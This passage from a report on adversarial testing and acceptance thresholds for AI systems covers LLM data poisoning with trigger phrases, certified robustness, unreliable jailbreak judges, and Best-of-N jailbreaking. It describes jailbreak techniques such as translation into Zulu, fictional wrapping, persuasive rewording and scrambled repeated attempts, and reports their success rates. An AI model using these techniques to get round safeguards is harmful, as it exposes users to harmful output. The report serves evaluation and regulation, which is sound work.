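Backdoors are a harder problem for any measure based on inputs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. These documents caused the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

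If an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples however large the training data is, a larger data set offers little protection. Before this study, it was natural to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The study planted a crude behaviour in fairly small models, so it is weaker evidence about subtle behaviours, such as favouring certain candidates, or about the largest models.

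If a backdoor's trigger is five tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers. A tester could cover every pair of conditions, test every category of prompt injection and fill every cell of an archive without entering the actual trigger. A directed search may not help either, because text close to the trigger may have no effect.

Maiorano makes a similar point about his own tests, which left out data poisoning because it happens in the training pipeline. A provider needs a separate measure for that pipeline, such as the share of training documents whose origin it has checked. The provider can also add documents containing a harmless trigger to a copy of the data and see whether its screening finds them. A company that builds on someone else's model can do this only for the data it adds, and has to rely on the supplier for the rest.

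### From tested points to proven regions

Testing more inputs never rules out a failure on the untested inputs between them. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* argues that a worst-case guarantee needs a measure of distance between attacks and a "covering radius", the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one. The tester also needs to know how much the model's output can change over that distance.

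A Lipschitz constant supplies this limit. It is the smallest number *k* for which

‖*f(x)* − *f(x′)*‖ ≤ *k* · ‖*x* − *x′*‖

holds for every pair of inputs. The imaginary lender from the section on generating attacks scored applicants with weights of 2, −1 and 3. If no feature moves by more than *δ*, the score can move by at most (2 + 1 + 3) × *δ* = 6*δ*. The applicant's score was 0.5 and anything above zero meant refusal, so no change smaller than 0.5 / 6 ≈ 0.083 per feature could win approval. This covers every such change, including those nobody has tried.

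A neural network's constant is much harder to find. Multiplying the constants of its layers gives a safe upper limit, but often a very loose one. Ten layers that can each double a difference give a limit of 1,024, even if no real input comes near it. A limit that loose makes the proven distance too small to be useful. Some developers avoid this by designing each layer so that it cannot enlarge differences, which restricts what the network can learn. ETSI includes the constant among its direct measures of robustness, but warns that calculating it may be infeasible.

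ETSI also distinguishes local robustness, where the answer stays the same within a given distance of one input, from global robustness, where this holds for every input. No useful credit model can meet the global definition as written, since some applicants will always be just above or below the threshold. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs, rather than of all possible inputs, that the model classifies correctly and for which the answer is proven to stay the same under any change within a stated distance.

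### Formal verification

A verifier tries to prove this for one input at a time. In a common method, it replaces each feature with the range of values that the attacker could choose and passes the ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose a neuron calculates 2*a* − *b*, where *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must be between 0.5 (2 × 0.4 − 0.3) and 1.1 (2 × 0.6 − 0.1). If the lowest possible score for the correct answer is higher than the highest possible score for any other, no attack within the limit can succeed.

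The ranges tend to grow wider than the values the network can produce, because the method ignores how the neurons' values are related. A verifier that can't reach a conclusion may split the region into smaller pieces and try each one. It ends with a proof, an adversarial example or a timeout. A report should list unresolved cases separately, since they are neither passes nor failures.

The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Reluplex, an early verifier from 2017, handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Later tools can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, usually for small changes to the input. Simple credit models are much easier to verify. The lender who scores all 2,800 combinations of the fields an applicant controls has a complete proof for that applicant without special software.

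Verifiers can also contain mistakes. Talluri cites a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that revealed bugs in three established verifiers. Running ordinary attacks inside a supposedly proven region is a useful check, because a single success would show that the proof or the software is wrong.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals, so it works for much larger models. The system adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and gives the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. If the most common answer has a probability of at least *p*, and *p* is more than one half, the smoothed system's answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

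*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily. If an attacker moves the input by a distance *d*, the probability of the original answer is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*). In the example, this lower bound is about 75% at a distance of 0.3 and falls to 50%, where another answer could win, at 0.64. More noise increases the radius for a given *p* but makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers *p*.

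Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from thousands of noisy copies and uses the lower end of a confidence interval. This leaves a small, known chance that the guarantee is wrong. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed system, so it does not apply if a company sells the original model instead, perhaps because classifying thousands of copies of each photograph would be too slow.

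*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, using a network with about 25 million parameters. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the smoothing noise before classification. The classifier had 305 million parameters and the diffusion model had 552 million.

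Proofs for the L-infinity norm have lagged behind. In 2022, a specially designed network reached a certified accuracy of about 40% on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The best two models in Talluri's list keep about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit. Because these are different models, the gap does not measure how many successful attacks AutoAttack misses. Part of the gap arises because making a network easy to analyse lowers its accuracy. Later work may have improved on all these certified figures, but a provider that insists on proof will probably still lose a good deal of accuracy.

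### What a proof for one norm leaves out

A radius of 0.64 is small. In a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, it allows an attacker to shift every pixel by 0.0064, on a scale from 0 to 1. The patch described in the section on threat models changed 400 pixels by 0.5 each, an L2 distance of 10, which is more than 15 times the radius. A patch of that size would stay within the radius only if it changed each pixel by no more than 0.032, which would make it almost invisible. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover the larger changes an attacker can make with a printed sticker. A proof against patches would have to cover every position and pattern for a patch of a given size.

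Paraphrases fit even less well, because two sentences can mean the same thing and share almost no words. No small numerical distance contains all the ways to write an instruction. A verifier can cover every replacement from a fixed list of synonyms, but an applicant can write a new sentence. It is often easier to prove something about the software around a language model, for instance that it can send emails only to the address on the application.

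Resistance to one kind of change is also poor evidence of resistance to others. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 image models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing against the worst of these attacks, even where their average results had improved.

| | Combinations of conditions | Attack types | Proven regions |
|---|---|---|---|
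| What the tester counts | Pairs or larger groups of values that appear in a test | Categories or grid cells with at least one attack | Test inputs with a correct answer and a proof that it holds within a stated distance |
| Denominator | All possible groups of that size for the chosen factors | All categories in one edition of a list, or all cells in a grid | All test inputs |
| What full coverage would mean | Every such group has appeared at least once | Someone has tried every listed type at least once | No change within the distance can alter the answer for any test input |
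| What it would leave untested | Larger groups, missing factors and other inputs with the same values | Stronger attacks of the same type, and types not on the list | Larger changes, other kinds of change and inputs outside the test set |

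## Deciding whether a system passes

At the end of a test campaign, the provider has to work out which of thousands of outputs are failures. A test oracle is the rule or device used to decide whether a single test has passed. For a payroll program, the oracle can be a table of correct tax amounts, but the correct answer for a credit model is whether the applicant would repay. That takes years to find out, and the lender never learns it for applicants it refused.

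### Recognising a wrong answer

ETSI describes two ways to judge a system's output without knowing the correct answer. In one, differential testing, the tester runs each input through the system and through a second system that does the same job, and treats a disagreement as a sign of a fault. A lender could use its previous model as the second system. The method produces false alarms when only the second system is wrong, and it misses any fault that both share. Two models trained on the same loan records could easily accept the same false income.

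The other way is to use a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond to a known change in the input. For example, adding hidden instructions to a CV should not raise its grade. The tester only has to compare the outputs before and after the change, but the rule must be correct. For a credit system, a correct rule is that the same person with the same finances should get the same decision, whatever income they state. The simpler rule that a higher stated income should not change the decision is wrong, because a sensible credit model takes income into account. To satisfy the correct rule, the system needs more than the stated figure, such as payslips to check it against.

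Randomness complicates the comparison. Suppose a CV screener shortlists an unaltered CV in 6 of 20 runs, and the same CV with hidden text in 9 of 20. That difference could easily be due to chance, but chance would be an unlikely explanation for 60 and 90 out of 200. ETSI therefore also allows oracles that return a probability instead of a verdict.

### Automated judges

Free text is harder to assess, and 100,000 replies are too many for people to read, so testers usually use an automated judge. This may be a list of keywords, a trained classifier or another language model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The table gives the share of requests for which each judge reported a successful attack, averaged over the three models.

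| Attack | Keyword list | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the request into languages such as Zulu | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Wrap the request in layers of science fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Reword the request persuasively | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The keyword judge counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When the researchers read 50 of one model's replies to the translation attack, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it. The other two judges disagreed with each other, and neither was consistently stricter. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that only human labels could establish which was right.

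*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) supplies human labels for 6,642 replies from attacks on four models. An automated judge had flagged all of them as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437, about 22%. The researchers then gave four other judges a sample in which half the replies were harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining them did not solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

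These cases were hard because a judge had already flagged every reply, so the sample contained few of the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. Accuracy over a whole test campaign would be much higher. The sample also cannot show how many harmful replies the first judge missed. Newer judges may do better. But a reported success rate counts flagged replies as successes, and most of the flagged replies in this study were false alarms.

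### Correcting for the judge's errors

A provider that knows how often its judge errs can correct the result. Let *F* be the share of outputs that the judge flags, *s* the share of true failures that it catches, *c* the share of sound outputs that it clears, and *θ* the true failure rate. The flagged outputs are the failures it catches plus the sound outputs it flags by mistake:

*F* = *sθ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *θ*)

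Solving for the true rate gives

*θ* = (*F* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

If a judge flags 10% of outputs, catches 90% of true failures and clears 95% of sound outputs, the true failure rate is 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. Of 10,000 outputs, about 588 would be failures, and the judge would catch 529 of them. It would also flag 471 of the 9,412 sound outputs. Nearly half of the flagged outputs would be false alarms, even with this fairly good judge, because sound outputs are much more common than failures.

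Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which dates from 1978, and add a confidence interval. The provider has to estimate *s* and *c* from outputs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If the provider had judged 2,000 outputs, and people had labelled a separate 200 failures and 200 sound outputs, the 95% interval around the 5.9% would run from about 1.5% to 9.2%. Most of that width comes from having only 200 labelled sound outputs, so labelling more of them would narrow the interval much more than running more attacks would.

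The correction is unreliable when the judge is weak. If *s* and *c* are both 55%, the formula divides by 0.1, so a one-percentage-point error in *F* becomes a ten-point error in the result. If the judge is no better than a coin flip, the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of labelled outputs for several models can also produce severe bias if the judge's error rates differ between those models.

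Those differences can be large even when the judge's overall accuracy is the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that each fail in 50% of cases and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge makes more false alarms on the first system and misses more failures on the second, so it reports failure rates of 60% for the first and 46% for the second. A provider should therefore label a fresh sample for each system and each type of attack. If the judge flags few outputs, the provider can have people check all of them, which removes the false alarms but not the missed failures.

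### What zero failures prove

Suppose the oracle is reliable and a system passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate.

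When no attempts succeed, some software wrongly reports an interval from 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an exact upper bound of 3.6% for one of its test cells with no successes. A two-sided 95% interval gives that figure for 100 trials. The one-sided bound is 3.0%, so a report should state which kind it uses.

The calculation is also valid only if the tests are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one hidden instruction in the same CV give evidence closer to that of one test than of 300 independent tests.

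The bound applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. If one in every 1,000 possible false applications gets through, there is a 74% chance that a random sample of 300 will include none that do. But someone trying to cheat the system will search for an application that works, and may find one within a dozen attempts if they learn from each refusal.

The solution is to sample 300 applicants at random and run a complete attack on each. If the attack fails for all of them, the tester can claim that this attack, with this budget, succeeds for fewer than about 1% of such applicants. A better attack could still succeed more often.

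This rate differs from the rate of failures in use, which also depends on how many people attack. *SCARCE* (2026) points out that running a fixed set of attacks does not provide that figure. If 1% of applicants cheat and 2% of the cheats succeed, 2 in every 10,000 applications are successful frauds. The share of applicants who cheat is hard to estimate and would rise if a working method spread online.

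### Attackers who keep trying

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This assumes that every target is equally vulnerable. The same average of 1% can lead to very different results:

| How the risk is spread over targets | One attempt each | 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Every target gives way 1% of the time | 1% | 63% |
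| Half give way 2% of the time, half never | 1% | 43% |
| One in 100 always gives way, the rest never | 1% | 1% |

A tester can tell these cases apart only by repeating the attack on the same targets.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) showed that persistence greatly increased the chance of getting a harmful reply from the chatbots of the time. Their program made random changes to 159 harmful requests, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, and kept trying each one until it got a harmful reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful replies to 0.6% of the requests when asked once without changes. With changes, that rose to 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost about $9 in total and succeeded for half of the requests.

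Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 will almost certainly report at least one false success in 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged reply by hand. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for false alarms on one small model, the Best-of-N attack fell from first to last in success rate among the attacks tested.

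### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testing every case 10,000 times is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the result from fewer attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted a curve in which −log(success rate) falls as a power of the number of attempts. From the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test because it understates the risk.

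Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead model how vulnerability varies between requests, using a family of curves called the Beta distribution. If *A(n)* is the success rate after *n* attempts, their prediction for a larger number *N* is

*A(N)* = 1 − (1 − *A(n)*) · (*n*/*N*)^*α*

The parameter *α* is estimated from the early results, and a higher value means that success rises faster. If attacks have succeeded on 40% of requests after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3, the predicted success rate after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%. In the experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on the first 100 were off by an average of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

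The Beta curve does not fit every attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* found two groups of requests, one that succeeded on nearly every attempt and another that rarely did, and a single Beta curve cannot represent both. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. A provider that uses a forecast should check it by running the full number of attempts on a small random sample of cases.

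Predicting rare failures across many different requests is harder still. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each request was to produce a harmful reply and extrapolated from the ten riskiest. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones and that attackers do not adapt, so it suits ordinary chatbot use better than determined attacks.

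A provider that owns its model can also use the method in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026). The paper studied a model that its developers had trained further to avoid a particular fault, such as comparing passwords in a way that leaks information through timing. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures before or after the extra training, so they could not show whether the training had helped.

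The researchers calculated how the training had changed the model's word probabilities, then pushed those probabilities in the opposite direction until the fault became common. They measured the fault's rate in this altered model and used it to estimate the rate in the real one. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and about 1,000 labelled runs were enough to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. The method requires the model from both before and after the training, and a fault that the tester has already identified. It estimates how often a given prompt causes that fault, so testers still need to search for worse prompts.

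### An acceptance criterion for the credit model

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to set its metrics and thresholds before testing. A bare number such as "2%" is not enough, because a provider could reach almost any number by choosing a weak attacker or a lenient judge. For a lender's scoring system, a usable criterion might look like this:

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An applicant with a dishonest broker's help, who can change stated income, loan purpose and card balances within listed limits |
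| Budget | 200 trial applications per applicant, each answered only yes or no |
| Metric | Share of refused applicants for whom the attack obtains an approval |
| Threshold | 2% for loans up to €25,000 and 0.5% for larger ones |
| Confidence | One-sided 95% upper bound must be below the threshold |
| Severity | Larger loans have a stricter limit because each wrongful approval does more damage |

The thresholds should depend on how much harm a successful attack would do. If the lender refuses 40,000 smaller loans a year and expects 5% of those applicants to use such a broker, a 2% success rate means 40 wrongful loans. At an average loss of €5,000, they would cost the lender €200,000 a year. Some of the borrowers would also end up with debts they could not repay, and under a law meant to protect people, that matters more than the lender's losses. The 5% is a guess, and the provider should record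 it so that others can challenge it.

With 1,000 applicants in the test for smaller loans, the system passes if the attack succeeds for at most 12 of them. A system with a true attack success rate of 1.5% meets the 2% limit but would pass only about one time in four, while one with a true rate of 0.8% would pass about 94% of the time. A provider whose system is close to the limit therefore needs a larger test or a better system. For the larger loans, a test of 600 applicants with no successful attacks would be just enough to pass.

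If the attack succeeded for 9 of the 1,000 and none of the 600, the provider could defend this statement:

> In March 2027 the provider tested version 4.2 of the scoring system, including its income checks, on a copy of the live service. It randomly selected applicants who had been refused in the previous six months. For each applicant, attack software could change the stated income, loan purpose and card balances within the limits in Annex A, and received up to 200 yes-or-no answers from the system. The software obtained approvals for 9 of 1,000 applicants for loans up to €25,000 and none of 600 applicants for larger loans. The one-sided 95% upper bounds on these success rates are 1.6% and 0.5%, both below the limits set in January 2027. The test did not cover forged documents, help from bank staff, other attack methods or later versions.

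The second bound is 0.498% before rounding, so the full report should give the extra digits. The last sentence of the statement keeps the claim as specific as Owotogbe and colleagues require.

### When to stop, and what to do after a failure

The provider should also fix the number of tests in advance. A system with a true failure rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of getting through 150 tests without a failure, which is the risk of error the provider has accepted. But if the provider runs a new batch of 150 after each batch that contains a failure, and reports only the first clean batch, the chance of a pass within ten batches rises to about 39%. Testing ten slightly different versions and reporting the best one causes a similar problem.

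A provider that wants to look at the results before testing ends can divide the permitted 5% across the planned looks, for example 1% at each of five. It then needs more tests for the same threshold, but can stop early if the system does very well. Whatever the plan, the report should include every batch.

Each attack needs its own stopping rule too. Once the software gets an applicant approved, it can move on to the next, as long as it records how many attempts it made. If the share of successes is still rising when the budget runs out, testers should report this, because an attacker with a slightly larger budget would succeed more often.

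A tester whose aim is to find weaknesses can be more flexible, because one real success proves that a weakness exists. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to choose which prompts to keep testing after a first round finds nothing. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it concentrates the tests on suspicious cases, so the share of failed tests no longer estimates the failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly distinguish red teaming that looks for examples of bad behaviour from red teaming that measures how common it is.

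After a failed test, a provider will naturally retrain the model on the attacks that worked. If the provider then repeats the same test, the model may pass because it has learned those particular cases. The provider should keep a separate group of applicants for the final test and use their data in a new attack on the repaired model. If the model fails again and is repaired, those applicants have become part of development, and the next final test needs new ones. This can use up data quickly, particularly for rare kinds of applicant, but reusing applicants would make the result impossible to interpret.

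### Comparing success rates

A buyer can fairly compare two suppliers' figures only if the attackers had similar budgets. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published claim that one jailbreak method, with a success rate of 89%, was more effective than another, with 31%. The first figure counted a request as a success if any of 392 replies was harmful, while the second used only one reply per request. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 attempts would produce at least one harmful reply about 98% of the time, so the comparison showed very little about which method was better.

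They also sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model without using any jailbreak method. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that made the model's replies unusually random, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though a slightly different system judged the replies. Many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, so a model that answers them has not failed. One, for example, asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

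Changing the budget can even reverse a ranking. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons, an attack that rewrote requests beat the science-fiction attack by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 replies and the science-fiction attack could collect only one. When both could collect five, the rewriting attack lost by 50 points. The researchers had also reduced the number of separate searches that the rewriting attack could run, so the reply limit may not explain the whole reversal.

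Two attacks that use the same number of replies may not take the same effort, since one may need hours of computing to prepare each message. A buyer should ask for the number of attempts, the computing used, the judge and the test cases. Better still, the buyer could have one tester attack both products in the same way.

### Should the law set the numbers?

The AI Act leaves providers to set the thresholds for passing. The main argument for fixed legal limits is that a company assessing its own credit or recruitment system has an obvious interest in lenient thresholds. Fixed limits would also give inspectors something to enforce and let buyers compare products. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) argues that the gap between the Act's general duties and concrete checks makes evidence hard to compare between companies and countries. The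 red-teaming entry in the paper's own list of checks covers whether adversarial testing takes place but sets no pass mark.

Buscemi and colleagues also explain that a single number would be hard to set because many of the Act's duties depend on a system's purpose and surroundings. A 2% attack success rate might be tolerable for a system that handles small loans but disastrous for a face-recognition gate at a laboratory. If the law set a limit, companies could also train their systems for the specified test, as they can with China's pass marks.

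Measurement is a more basic obstacle. The same translation attack on the same models succeeded 96.0% or 2.7% of the time, depending on the judge. A law that capped the success rate at 5% without specifying the judge, attacker and budget would leave companies nearly as much freedom as they have now, while making their results look more objective.

Standards bodies could define the test method before regulators set a limit. A standard for credit scoring could specify a minimum attacker capability, a number of trial applications, a confidence level and a report format. Once a regulator had comparable results from a few dozen lenders, it could set a maximum attack success rate. Providers would still have to test against stronger attackers where their own risk assessment called for it. The first limits would probably be too lenient or too strict, but a regulator can revise a number in a standard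 more easily than one in the Act. Until there are limits, an inspector who doubts a provider's threshold can at least ask how the provider derived it from the expected harm.
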